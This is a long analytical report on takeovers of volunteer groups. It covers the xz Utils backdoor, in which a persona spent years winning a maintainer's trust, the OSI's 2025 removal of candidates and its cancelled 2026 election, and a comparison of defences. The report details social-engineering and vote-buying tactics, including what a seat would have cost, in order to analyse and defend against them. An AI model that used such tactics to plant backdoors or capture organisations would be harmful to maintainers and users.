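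Collin had maintained xz Utils since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) puts the project's community at around ten active members on its chat channel. Yet nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, relied on xz Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

The usual protections against a packed vote would not have helped here. Jia Tan contributed for about 14 months before changing the project's code directly, so a six-month waiting period would have been no obstacle.

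### The campaign for a second maintainer

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), published three days after the public disclosure, dates Tan's first patch to 29 October 2021. That patch was trivial, and the ones that followed over the next few months look harmless even in hindsight.

By 22 April 2022, Collin had accepted four of Tan's patches. That day, three days after Tan sent another, an account named Jigar Kumar complained that "Patches spend years on this mailing list." In May a second account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Kumar wrote in June that "The current maintainer lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore." Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited his ability to care for the project. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two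 versions, because "the community desires more".

The community Ens spoke for probably consisted of sockpuppets, although nobody has proved who ran them. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. Sockpuppets supplied votes on Croatian Wikipedia, but xz Utils had no vote to rig, so there they created the impression of public opinion for the one person whose decision counted.

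The effect of the pressure is less clear. The complaints probably hastened a promotion that Tan's work would have brought anyway, though the chronology concludes that the pressure worked. Collin had written on 19 May that Tan was helping him privately and might have a bigger role in future, and five of the seven messages the chronology lists from Kumar and Ens came after that. By 29 June he was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

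Tan's powers then grew in small steps:

| Date | What Jia Tan gained |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | membership of the project's organisation on GitHub, a code-hosting site |
| November 2022 | a share of the address that received bug reports |
| By 30 December 2022 | the right to change the code directly |
| March 2023 | the right to publish releases, and automatic bug alerts from a Google testing service |
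| January 2024 | control of the project's web page |

None of these steps was unusual for a volunteer taking over routine work. Przymus and Durieux found that Tan mostly wrote code in 2022 and did most of the maintenance in 2023. In all, Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several GitHub projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).

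Tan gained maintainer access by making contributions that looked legitimate. Most of them are still in the xz source code, according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025). Przymus and Durieux expect automation to reduce the effort such campaigns require, and AI agents that can submit patches make this concern more pressing.

In DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024), Christopher Robinson, who chaired the technical advisory council of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), found the attack unique in how well the attacker had studied and exploited the community's habits. He did not think the methods were new.

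### The tampered releases

Tan published the first tampered release, version 5.6.0, on 24 February 2024. Part of the backdoor was in the release package but missing from the public code, so the attack depended on Tan's right to publish releases. Tan built and signed the package alone, and the project did not require anyone else to compare it with the code. When Linux developers began seeing errors in early March, Tan gave a false explanation and released version 5.6.1, with an updated backdoor, on 9 March.

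The attacker still needed Linux distributions, which assemble and ship complete systems, to adopt the new version. Tan emailed a Fedora developer. On 25 March someone using the name Hans Jansen, who had contributed two patches in 2023, asked Debian to upgrade, and messages from other previously unknown addresses supported the request. Debian upgraded two days later.

On 28 March Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, privately warned Debian and a security list about the backdoor. Debian went back to an older version the same day, and Freund made the backdoor public on 29 March. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that few distributions had adopted the two versions, and mostly in pre-release systems.

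Tan never had complete control of the project. According to the Tukaani Project (2024), the name under which Collin publishes his software, only Collin had access to its main website and its own code server, and Tan could reach only what was on GitHub. GitHub suspended both men's accounts, Collin's until 2 April, but Collin could keep working from his own server. He published clean releases on 29 May. A long-standing contributor to xz Utils and the Gentoo distribution became the second main maintainer.

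### How far luck stopped it

Freund, writing as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, said he was running small performance tests and wanted the machine quiet when he saw the remote-login program using a surprising amount of processing power. He then remembered an odd error message from his PostgreSQL testing a few weeks earlier. He said he had not noticed any delay when logging in, which contradicts the popular version, repeated by Mastronardi (2026) in *Half a Second*, that he noticed a login taking half a second too long. The discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences", he wrote, and Reuters reported in *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry* (2024) that he later called the outcome "unreasonably lucky".

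Freund caught the tampered release partly by luck and partly because Linux distributions roll out new software in stages. Debian puts it into an "unstable" version first, moves it to "testing" after checks and a delay, and only later ships it to ordinary users. Freund was using the unstable version. Without those stages, the tampered release might have reached production servers before anyone had a reason to examine it.

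The chronology also mentions speculation that the attacker hurried because of a planned change to systemd, a core component of many Linux systems. The change was unrelated to the attack but would apparently have defeated it. A developer proposed it on 29 February and the systemd project accepted it on 5 March, though distributions would have needed time to adopt it. The attacker's haste might help explain the flaws that led to the backdoor's discovery.

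All of these protections came from outside xz Utils. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (2024) treats the case as a "systems problem" for which Collin is not to blame. That seems right, since he had followed the usual advice to overworked volunteers and found someone to share the work.

### The warning to other projects

On 15 April 2024 the heads of OpenSSF and of the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, warned that the xz attack might not be isolated. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a series of similar emails sent to OpenJS under different names. The senders wanted urgent action on unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" in a popular project and asked to become its maintainers, although they had done little work on it. OpenJS gave none of them access.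 Its staff saw a similar pattern at two popular JavaScript projects outside the foundation and alerted the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

Ginn and Arasaratnam listed the signs that maintainers should look for:

- little-known people who pursue a maintainer, or the project's host, in a friendly but aggressive and persistent way;
- a newcomer who asks to become a maintainer;
- endorsements from other unknown accounts, which may be sockpuppets;
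- patches containing files that people cannot read;
- deliberately obscure code;
- security problems that grow by small steps;
- departures from the project's usual way of building and publishing releases;
- false urgency that pushes a maintainer to cut a review short or skip a check.

They also advised maintainers to notice how an exchange made them feel, because messages that cause self-doubt or a sense of not doing enough may be part of an attack.

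The emails from Kumar and Ens fit several of these signs, but honest users write such emails too. Reuters described open-source mailing lists as full of complaints about technology giants demanding that volunteers fix problems for them. Some of the signs also would not have exposed Tan. The public record shows no request from Tan for promotion, since other accounts made the requests, and xz's test folder had contained unreadable files long before Tan arrived. The people who wrote to OpenJS were much cruder, because they asked for control before doing any work. The signs should be more reliable for detecting impatient impostors than patient ones.

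### What has changed since

Ginn and Arasaratnam called support for maintainers the main deterrent. They pointed to two existing funders, Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund and Alpha-Omega, which Microsoft, Google and Amazon pay for. Collin opened a donations account in January 2025. Money has reached small projects like his more slowly than larger ones. In July 2026 Mastronardi wrote that investment in open source was growing, but many small components still depended on a few overstretched and often unpaid volunteers.

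Funding would have made Collin less tired and perhaps harder to push, but it would not have helped him judge whether Jia Tan was honest. To guard against a dishonest maintainer, Ginn and Arasaratnam recommended that a second developer review even maintainers' changes. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* goes further and proposes collections of software in which several parties review each component and contributors' behaviour is monitored automatically. According to the paper, such a system would have made the xz Utils attack much harder.

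A second reviewer helps only if they are independent and catch the problem. The public record lists Collin as having accepted a February 2024 change that contained a disguised error. Either he missed it or the attacker forged his name. An attacker with several convincing accounts could also act as the second reviewer, so review depends on knowing who the reviewers are. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a US government meeting on software security in July 2025 stressed the importance of identifying the people behind the software they used. Ginn and Arasaratnam suggested asking whether anyone had met a maintainer at an event, but this test would count against honest volunteers who prefer to stay anonymous.

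Researchers have also looked for ways to spot such personas from their activity. *Beneath the Mask* reported that, as of August 2025, nobody had tried to automate the search for behaviour like Tan's in other projects. Such a search is difficult because Tan behaved mostly like a good contributor for more than two years.

Checks on releases have made more progress. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the programming language Go now compares its published tools with independent rebuilds. A similar comparison could have exposed the xz packages, but only if someone had examined the differences, because release packages normally differ a little from the public code. Some systems instead attach a signed record of how a release was made. In December 2024, attackers got malicious material into the genuine release process of the Python package Ultralytics, and the resulting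 releases carried valid records. Nesbitt points out that such a record does not show whether anyone reviewed the contents. It would be even less useful against a malicious maintainer whose job is to publish releases.

Another defence that became common in 2026 is the "cooldown", in which users wait a few days before installing a new version, in the hope that someone else finds any problem first. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, reports that many people consider this reasonable, though it has its critics. It suits attacks that people detect quickly. Freund raised the alarm 33 days after the first tampered xz release, so a seven-day wait would have ended almost four weeks too early. A cooldown can also fail without anyone noticing. In May 2026 a contributor to the software tool Nx installed a malicious package 77 minutes after it was published, because the installer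 was too old to apply the project's seven-day rule.

Nesbitt suggests that users could require a fresh review whenever a package changes hands. The argument for this dates to 2018, when a new maintainer of event-stream, a JavaScript package, added a component that later carried malicious code. At xz Utils, this rule would have required a review in March 2023, when Tan published a first release. The tampering began 11 months later, so the reviewers would probably have found a competent maintainer doing good work.

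### Who was responsible

Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind Jia Tan. Freund considered whether someone had broken into an honest maintainer's computer, but thought this less likely because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Reuters reported that many experts who examined the changes suspected a skilled hacker or team working for an intelligence service. The Intercept (2024) quoted an administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who saw no indication yet of whether a state was involved.

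The clearest physical clue to Tan's identity, the time zones recorded with Tan's changes, is weak. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, found that most were eight hours ahead of universal time, which matches China, and a few were two or three hours ahead, which matches eastern Europe. Bachmeyer (2024) objected, in a reply with the same title, that anyone can fake a computer's clock.

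The xz Utils case clearly meets two of the three tests for a takeover. Tan hid the purpose of joining, and a secret backdoor plainly opposed what the project was for. Outside direction, the third test, remains unproven. The number of people involved is also uncertain. Przymus and Durieux could not tell whether the patches from the Hans Jansen account were part of the plan or genuine improvements, though the chronology reports no other trace of Jansen online. In July 2026 Mastronardi wrote that the operator may never be identified.

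## Removed candidates and cancelled elections at the Open Source Initiative and Wikimedia

Members of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American charity, voted for more than a decade on who should join its board, but the board was free to ignore the results. In 2025 the OSI left three candidates out of the count after voting had ended. Two of them had campaigned to undo its definition of open-source AI, the OSI's most disputed decision. In 2026 the OSI cancelled the election.

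### What the AI definition leaves out

Bruce Perens and Eric Raymond founded the OSI in 1998 to maintain the Open Source Definition, Perens's list of conditions for software licences. The OSI reviews new licences and approves those that meet the definition. It cannot stop anyone from calling a product open source, but users and developers widely treat it as the arbiter, according to FOSS Force's *Petition Attempts to Force OSI to Release Complete Vote Count* (2025).

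AI models do not fit a definition written for software. A programmer with the source code can study and change all of a program, but a model's behaviour depends mainly on its parameters, which are learned from a very large body of data and cannot be read like code. In October 2024 the OSI released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. It asks developers to release the parameters, the code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to release the data itself.

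Many long-standing open-source developers objected that a system is open only if everything that went into it is open. Without the training data, outsiders cannot fully check what a model learned from, or remove some of the data and retrain the model. Perens said the definition did not adhere to open-source principles.

The OSI responds that developers often have no right to share their data because it includes copyrighted work or private records. Deb Bryant, who became the OSI's interim executive director after the dispute, has said that people at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and publishes models, did not want the data in the definition because they could not tell who owned it. She also conceded that the OSI had not done enough to help each side understand the other's position.

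Both sides want developers to release more than the parameters, which may be all that comes with an open-weight model. They disagree about whether a description of the training data can replace the data itself. A description lets researchers know what went in, but they can rebuild the system only if the web pages are still online and the commercial collections are still for sale. A rule requiring the data would exclude a developer who trained on medical records, however much else that developer published.

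Governments may end up using the OSI's definition. Bradley Kuhn, who works for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, stood for the OSI's board in 2025 as an opponent of the definition. Kuhn (2025) writes in *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections* that the OSI hoped to persuade the European Union and other governments to adopt it officially.

### Votes that did not bind the board

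The OSI's board appoints its own members, but from about 2013 it asked its paying individual members and its affiliates to vote on candidates for some of the seats. The affiliates were a mix of nonprofits and open-source projects that numbered about 76 in 2025 by Kuhn's count. Each group voted on four seats, a few at a time, by single transferable vote. The board then decided whether to appoint the winners, and by its own account it generally did.

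The OSI's publicity was unclear about whether members' votes were binding. An archived OSI page, *OSI Board of Directors*, called the board "member-elected" and only further down described the election results as advisory. The membership site told people they could "vote to elect board members" if they joined.

Bryant has explained that the OSI never updated its bylaws to match its elections because the board first wanted to see whether elections worked, and worried that such a large change might lead regulators to re-examine the organization's charitable status. These were ordinary reasons for caution, but they left the OSI for over ten years with elections that looked binding to anyone who had not read the detailed rules.

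### A missed deadline and a miscounted seat

The OSI announced its 2025 election on 22 January and took nominations until 17 February. Luke Faraone, a developer of the Linux distribution Debian, wanted to run in opposition to the OSI's AI definition and filed a nomination when it was still the evening of 17 February in California, where Faraone lives and the OSI is legally based. The OSI refused it because nominations had closed at 23:59 UTC, which was 3:59 p.m. in California.

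The OSI's website had given the date of the nomination deadline without a time zone. Tracy Hinds, the board chair, wrote that everyone qualified to stand had received emails with the time zone and that an extension "would be unfair to the other candidates", according to Slashdot's *Open Source Initiative*. Chad Whitacre, himself a candidate, reproduced one such email from 14 February in *Luke Missed the Memo*. Kuhn's sources found the full deadline in only one of at least three emails, and he noted that the nomination form still worked after the deadline.

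Perens accused the OSI of inventing a rule at the last minute to keep out an opponent. The email shows that the rule already existed, though the OSI publicized it poorly, giving three days' notice in one message. Critics also had a precedent from 2023, when Stefano Maffulli, then the executive director, mistakenly told members that voting would end a day later than planned, and the OSI extended the vote (FOSS Force, 2025). But an extra day of voting doesn't hurt the candidates, while a late nomination gives them another opponent. Reopening nominations to everyone for a few days would have met that objection.

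The second, worse mistake was that the OSI advertised one affiliate seat and two individual seats throughout the nomination period, when it should have been two affiliate seats and one individual seat. According to the OSI's notice, quoted in FOSS Force's *OSI’s Questionable Election Returns Questionable Results*, a candidate caught the error and staff corrected the ballots before voting opened. FOSS Force's later article on the petition wrongly puts the discovery after the vote, since Kuhn described the correction on 3 March and voting opened on 7 March.

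By then people had already made decisions based on the wrong seat counts. Kuhn had won nominations from four affiliates partly by telling them that there was only one affiliate seat, so anyone else they nominated would be running against him. Debian's leaders nominated nobody for the same reason, and Faraone sought an individual seat instead, which is why the nomination came so late. Kuhn wrote that if they had known of a second affiliate seat, Debian would have nominated Faraone for it a week before the deadline.

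Kuhn attributed every problem up to that point to honest error rather than rigging. He asked the OSI to reopen nominations, although the mistake had left him with two seats to compete for and few rivals. Whitacre, who was running against Kuhn's ally, supported the idea, but the OSI kept to its schedule.

### The reform slate

That ally was Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the open-source software company Red Hat. He and Kuhn ran as a slate, one in each electorate so that they would not compete. The main proposal of the four in their platform was to repeal the AI definition. They also wanted to rewrite a clause in the agreement that directors sign and to let directors do their work without proprietary software. According to Kuhn, one OSI leader told candidates at an orientation call that anyone who would not accept the existing terms on such matters should withdraw.

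Under the single transferable vote, a candidate needs a smaller share of the ballots when more seats are open. Based on the ballots in the final count, 47 from affiliates and 148 from individuals, correcting the number of seats lowered the quota in Kuhn's contest from 24 to 16 and raised it in Fontana's from 50 to 75.

The slate does not resemble entryism. Kuhn and Fontana published their aims under their own names. Kuhn had worked on free software governance since 1997, and Fontana had been the first director chosen by the individual members. There is also no sign of a recruiting drive. Members cast 159 votes in 2025. They had cast 164 in 2022, 194 in 2023 and 158 in 2024, according to figures that a participant compiled in the forum thread *OSI’s board of directors in 2025*.

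Kuhn found a contact at each of 55 affiliates and wrote to them individually, offering to discuss the platform. Within 12 hours of sending out the ballots, the OSI's election staff told affiliates by email that at least one candidate had been writing to them without their consent, and described them as being "spammed". Kuhn objected that no rule forbade writing to affiliates and that the orientation sessions had told candidates to learn what affiliates needed.

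The staff sent the message to voters who already had their ballots, though they may have been passing on a real complaint. The message named no candidate, but any affiliate who had heard from Kuhn would have known who it was about. The Sierra Club's leaders were sued over a ballot notice that also named no candidate.

### An agreement to sign after the vote

Voting closed at 10 a.m. in California on 17 March. An hour later, the OSI emailed the candidates who were not already directors to say that the board would consider them only if they signed its board agreement by 10 a.m. on 19 March. The OSI called this "a hard deadline" in the email, which Kuhn (2025) reproduced in full in *Signing Board Agreement Merely To Be Considered for a Directorship?*.

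The candidates had expected that only the winners would need to sign the board agreement. According to Kuhn (2025), in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results*, Fontana had asked about this at orientation, and Hinds had confirmed it.

Under the disputed clause, directors are to argue their case in the boardroom and then "support publicly all Board decisions, especially those that do not have unanimous consent". Fontana and Kuhn called it a code of silence in their platform. One participant in the candidates' forum thread *What do you think of the Board Agreement?* defended the clause, arguing that it applies only after the board has voted, so directors may still speak freely about a licence under review.

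Boards commonly ask for a clause like this, because a charity has trouble keeping its commitments if its own directors campaign against them. For these two candidates, though, the clause affected the central issue of their campaign, the AI definition, which the board had already approved. If they signed, they could argue for its repeal within the board but would have to defend it in public.

Maffulli gave the OSI's reason in the forum thread *Board Agreement required post-vote for all candidates?*. While the polls were open, the OSI had heard that some candidates might not intend to sign. It needed to know who the real candidates were before the count, so the board asked all candidates to confirm "for process efficiency". A director on the elections committee conceded in the same thread that the published timeline should have included this step.

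Kuhn and Fontana each returned a signed agreement with the disputed clause struck out or changed. A third candidate, Bentley Hensel, signed the agreement but missed the deadline because he had not checked his email in time. The OSI removed all three and counted the votes without them. Hinds told Open Source Watch, in *Open Source Initiative Election*, that Kuhn and Fontana had refused to sign and so "decided to make themselves ineligible". She said the agreement had existed in its current form for five years, and that no earlier candidate had run while publicly declining to sign it. Maffulli added that Kuhn and Fontana had signed a different version from the one the other directors and candidates signed.

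He was right about that, and a board that can reject a winner outright can also reject one who will not accept its terms. The efficiency argument is weaker. The single transferable vote needs a fixed list of candidates, so the count must be run again if a winner declines the seat, but a second count is quick. The OSI could have counted every ballot, published the result, asked the winners to sign, and recounted without anyone who refused. Everyone would then have known what the voters had advised and why the board had not followed that advice.

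The Open Source Initiative's board excluded three candidates from the election for directors, according to *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025), which did not name them. Four candidates remained for the two affiliate seats, which went to Carlo Piana, a sitting director who had helped to write the AI definition, and Ruth Suehle, the president of the Apache Software Foundation. The affiliates cast 47 valid ballots and one empty one. McCoy Smith, a lawyer, won the individual members' single seat against four others, in a vote with 148 valid ballots and 11 empty ones.

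The 11 empty ballots are the only hint about the votes for excluded candidates. Some may have been blank when cast, but a ballot that ranked only an excluded candidate would also have become empty once the OSI removed that name. Even if all 11 came from such voters, they would show only that a few members wanted one of the excluded candidates and nobody else. Most supporters of the slate would probably have ranked other people too, so their ballots would have counted for those people and the results would not show their support for the slate.

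### The petition for the full results

Ian Kelling, then a board member of the Free Software Foundation, and Aaron Wolf, another free-software advocate, started a petition asking the OSI to publish the full results. Kelling had become a paying member to vote. He pointed out that the OSI advertised a vote in return for a donation, "but that isn't true if they won't even count your vote".

By early 2026 the petition had hundreds of signatures, about a dozen of them from former OSI directors, according to Kuhn. He said he believed that he and Fontana had won, but that he no longer wanted the seats and only wanted to see the numbers. Bryant replied that the board had made the decision before her time and promised to raise the matter at the next meeting. The draft minutes of the February meeting do not mention it.

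FOSS Force, which had attacked the election throughout, thought the demand for signatures suited the leadership because the two reformers would have to drop out or accept the gag. That was the effect, but whether the leadership intended it is unproven. Hensel's removal does not fit that motive well, since nobody has suggested that the OSI had any reason to fear him. Still, the demand differs from the earlier mistakes, which Kuhn himself called innocent, because by Maffulli's account the board made it in response to what it had heard about particular candidates.

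The OSI reviewed the election in April 2025 and accepted part of the criticism. It said it would check candidates' eligibility before voting began and ask them to sign a candidate agreement when they were nominated. Had that rule been in place that year, Kuhn and Fontana could have decided in February whether to accept the clause, and their supporters could have found other candidates. The review did not discuss publishing the missing votes.

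### What a bloc of new members would have cost

One of Kuhn's arguments against such elections did not depend on the OSI's mistakes. He wrote that wherever members can buy a vote, a company with enough money can buy memberships for its employees and dominate the result. The OSI does not let companies join as voting members, but its *Get involved* page offers any individual a vote for $50 a year, and that rule would not stop an employer from reimbursing the fee.

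If 149 people had joined in 2025 and all ranked the same candidate first in an election for one individual director, that candidate would have won on the first count, however everyone else voted. Their ballots and the 148 valid ballots from existing members would have totalled 297, which makes the quota for a single seat 149. At $50 each, joining would have cost them $7,450. If the 11 members who cast empty ballots had also opposed them, they would have needed 160 people and $8,000. With two individual seats open, as the OSI first announced, 75 recruits could have been sure of winning one for $3,750.

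A group trying to capture the OSI election would not have needed to plan far ahead. According to *How to Vote in the 2025 OSI Election* (Whitacre, 2025), anyone who joined before 7 March could vote in the ballot that opened that day. Candidates' names were due on 28 February, so the group had a week to choose a candidate and sign up voters. Winning all five seats in the Sierra Club's 2016 election would have cost over a hundred times as much as winning the OSI election.

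The $7,450 might have bought little influence. The winner would have been one of about a dozen directors, the board could have refused to appoint them, and the agreement would have barred them from publicly criticising the board's decisions once appointed. Making the vote advisory protected the OSI against a purchased majority, but ordinary members were told that they had a power they lacked.

### The election that did not happen

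Bryant asked the board in January 2026 to skip that spring's election and rethink how it chose directors. The Open Source Initiative's draft minutes, *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026), list her three reasons. Two of the three staff members who used to run the elections had left, which made further errors more likely. The OSI was about to hire a permanent executive director, who would have had to settle in while the board was changing. And in her experience, going back to the first elections, they had not achieved what the board wanted.

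Simon Phipps, a former OSI president who attended as a guest, reminded the directors that they had wanted a large number of members to vote, to show that the OSI represented the many parts of the open-source world. Bryant told a conference soon afterwards that the OSI had attracted 350 members within a year of starting elections and still had fewer than 500. She also said that nobody from Africa, South America or Asia had joined the board since the elections began.

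Hinds moved to hold no election in the spring. Josh Berkus opposed the motion and the other directors approved it, a vote of ten to one going by the attendance list. The minutes give no reason for his dissent. The directors then voted without opposition to set up a working group on governance.

The Open Source Initiative's public explanation was blunter. Its *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026) described the elections as "performatively democratic while being gameable and representative of only a small group". The last part is plainly true of a contest with 159 ballots. "Performatively democratic" is also fair, and close to what Kuhn had written ten months earlier, when he accused the OSI of manufacturing consent and said he would support an honest return to a board that picks its own successors.

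"Gameable" is harder to assess because the OSI gave no example. The arithmetic supports the word if it meant that a small bloc could buy a seat. The OSI also had to repeat one earlier vote after an incident that FOSS Force described as a hack in *After Last Year’s Hack, OSI Elects New Board Members Without Incident*. Nothing supports the word if it referred to the reform slate, which brought no visible influx of voters.

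Readers of LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* (2026) disagreed about the decision. One complained that the OSI had waited most of a year and then used the approach of the next election as an excuse to cancel it. The reader also objected to the OSI calling its elections an "experiment", since Debian had been electing its leader for about as long as the OSI had existed. Kelling defended the OSI on both points, although he was running the petition against it. He wrote that volunteer boards deliberate slowly and that elections like the OSI's are unusual for an American charity. In *2026 OSI Elections Update*, shujisado (2026), a more sympathetic member, thought the confusion might have arisen because the OSI had not explained the board's role clearly enough to candidates or voters. He had seen no major problem in 2025 that would have affected the outcome, though nobody outside the OSI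 can confirm this without the full count.

The cancellation also kept two directors in office. At its next meeting, the board accepted an offer from Chris Aniszczyk and Anne-Marie Scott to stay until October 2026, according to the Open Source Initiative's *2026-02-20 Board Meeting* (2026). The board thanked Berkus for his service as a director and as chair of the licence committee.

The working group's first six members, listed in the same minutes, were all sitting directors who had voted to cancel the election, including Scott. They knew the OSI well but had an obvious stake in the answer. The group's brief was also tilted, since the board asked it to look at models in which boards "remain self-perpetuating" and gather outside advice more than once a year. Bryant said the group was free to recommend a different kind of election.

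The group asked the public how the OSI should choose its directors in the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Governance Survey* (2026). It kept individual answers confidential unless respondents asked otherwise, and planned to analyse them by type of stakeholder. Its recommendations were due to go to the full board in September 2026.

On 2 December the OSI published the group's update, *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised* (2026), and introduced it by committing to transparent governance that fits both the bylaws and the needs of the ecosystem. These aims conflict because the bylaws leave every appointment to the sitting directors, while the petition's signatories want a say that the directors cannot set aside unseen.

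### Candidates removed before the vote at Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, which banned the Chinese and Serbian editors, also has a mixed board. Affiliated groups select some trustees, volunteers at large select others, and the board appoints the rest. A two-time candidate for that board, commenting under LWN's report, thought the OSI was repeating Wikimedia's troubles of the 2010s. The commenter could not remember the Foundation ever cancelling an election, but said it had once changed its term limits with much the same effect. The commenter also said it had held repeated consultations when a vote did not go as expected.

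By 2025 candidates had to be shortlisted before volunteers could vote for them. Days before voting began that October, the board removed two shortlisted candidates, and volunteers protested. One volunteer who raised the case at a conference a few months later could only speculate about the real reasons, and asked how a body based in the United States but serving the whole world could keep legal threats there from affecting its elections. The question shows what some volunteers suspected, but it is not evidence that such a threat led to the removals.

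The Wikimedia Foundation removed two candidates before voting began, so voters knew whom they could choose and no votes had to be discarded. The OSI's members spent ten days ranking candidates before the board removed Kuhn and Fontana. However, the OSI still holds ballots that would show how much support the two had, whereas nobody will ever know how Wikimedia's volunteers would have voted on the removed candidates.

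A proposal for stricter eligibility rules followed in July 2026. With published rules, people can know before they stand whether they qualify, an assurance the two candidates of 2025 lacked even after they were shortlisted. Such rules protect voters more if they set tests that outsiders can check, such as a minimum period of service, than if they let the board judge who is suitable.

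## Which defences worked, and what they cost

The OSI's board used its defences against candidates who had hidden nothing, so a fair comparison must include the people a defence shuts out as well as the takeovers it stops. The table covers the main cases discussed so far and adds one from the OpenStreetMap Foundation, the British nonprofit that supports a free, volunteer-drawn map of the world.

| Case | How the group got in | What it needed | Result | What decided it | Who was shut out |
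|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and Militant, 1964–1991 | Supporters joined local parties and the youth wing | Majorities on party bodies | Labour expelled 219 people and most of the rest left | Trade unions' block votes | Militant's supporters |
| RSPCA, 2000–2001 | Hunt supporters applied to join | Enough votes to reverse a policy | The policy stood | The society refused applications | 500 applicants, and others who never answered its questions |
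| Electrical code, 1980 | Steel companies paid for 230 recruits | A majority at one meeting | Won by four votes | Rivals learned of the plan too late to recruit | The maker of plastic conduit |
| Sierra Club, 2004 | Outside groups urged supporters to join | Three to five of the five open seats | Lost all five | Turnout rose from 8.7% to 23% | Nobody |
| Swedish OOXML vote, 2007 | 23 Microsoft partners joined in two weeks | More yes votes than noes | Won, then annulled | One participant had voted twice | All the members, since Sweden abstained |
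| Island Landmarks, 2012 | About 60 islanders paid $25 each | A majority at one special meeting | Won, after four years in court | The bylaws did not require the board to accept applicants | The old directors |
| Croatian Wikipedia, 2011–2020 | Insiders promoted their allies | Control of who became an administrator | Held power for about a decade | Volunteers from other editions | Editors whom the group blocked |
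| Chinese Wikipedia, 2017–2021 | Members allegedly canvassed for one another | About a third of votes to block a candidate | Seven bans and 12 demotions | The Wikimedia Foundation's staff | Demoted administrators, who had no appeal |
| OpenStreetMap Foundation, 2018 | 100 accounts tied to one company joined in a day | Unknown | Could not vote | A 30-day waiting period | The 100 account holders |
| xz Utils, 2021–2024 | One persona did useful work | One maintainer's trust | Published a backdoor | A developer outside the project noticed it | Nobody |
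| OSI, 2025 | Two reformers stood openly | A seat each, then the board's approval | Removed before the count | A demand to sign an agreement after voting closed | Three candidates and their voters |

### Waiting periods

One hundred accounts joined the OpenStreetMap Foundation on 15 November 2018, when it had about 1,040 members. Most of their email addresses led to one internet address at GlobalLogic, a company that does mapping work for other firms, according to the foundation's *100 new OSMF membership accounts on 2018.11.15*. Only people who had been members for 30 days could vote in the board election due on 15 December. The foundation took this to mean that they had to join before 15 November, so the accounts were less than a day late. It admitted that the rule could be read differently, and GlobalLogic appealed the deadline to the board.

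The board could also have rejected the accounts, and in the first seven days it did not need to give a reason. It heard about them on the fifth day and voted down a proposal to reject them all while volunteers investigated.

Two volunteers, Steve and Guillaume (2019), spent more than a month on the investigation. All the entries were for associate membership, came from the same email provider, gave no mapping username and had no capital letters in the names (Spreng and Rischard, 2019). GlobalLogic said that none of the accounts was fake. The investigators concluded that the company had run an organised campaign and made contradictory statements about it. They strongly suspected an attempt to influence the election but could not establish a motive. Guillaume Rischard, one of the two, had been a candidate in that election, so their conclusions call for some caution, but the similarities between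 the entries did not depend on his judgement. GlobalLogic offered to withdraw the memberships, and in February 2019 the board accepted.

The investigators' report reached the board 41 days after the accounts joined and 11 days after the election. This delay is the best argument for the longer wait that members adopted in December 2019, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Annual General Meetings/2019/Suggested AoA Changes revised* (2019). New members must now wait 90 days to vote, so a similar investigation would finish about seven weeks before those members could vote. The board also got 30 days to reject an applicant, but a 41-day investigation would miss that deadline.

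A waiting period works against organisers who act late. The steel companies easily met a 30-day deadline in Boston, and that deadline then kept their rival from recruiting in response. The foundation called its 90-day rule "one small building block" and conceded that people could still game the system by planning further ahead.

The waiting period can also shut out honest members. In 2024 the foundation told 122 people that they had joined or rejoined too recently to vote. Eighteen of them wrote back, proved they were eligible and got their ballots, according to Spreng in *Comments from Michael (datendelphin) on the AGM transcript*. Other eligible people who did not write back may have lost their vote. Most of the late corrections that year came from faulty software for checking whether volunteers had mapped enough to qualify for free membership. Because of the waiting period, an error like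 this could deprive long-standing contributors of their vote.

### Mobilising members, and the OSGeo debate

The Sierra Club election is the only case in the table where ordinary members voted down a slate. Mobilising members requires early warning, which the plastic-conduit maker in Boston lacked, and a large enough membership, which Island Landmarks lacked. It also tempts incumbents to use the organisation's money and mailings against their challengers, which was the complaint in the Sierra Club lawsuits.

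An organisation can prepare by enlarging its active membership before anyone attacks it. "Resilience by numbers: get more members" was one of Spreng and Rischard's lessons from 2018. The OpenStreetMap Foundation charged £15 a year, with a waiver for people who could not easily pay, until 2020, when it also began to offer free membership to anyone who had contributed substantially, for instance by mapping on 42 days in the past year. In *Growth of the OpenStreetMap Foundation membership*, Schouppe (2020) reported that membership rose from 1,503 to 1,939 in under three months, and argued that a larger membership makes it harder to "buy your way into power".

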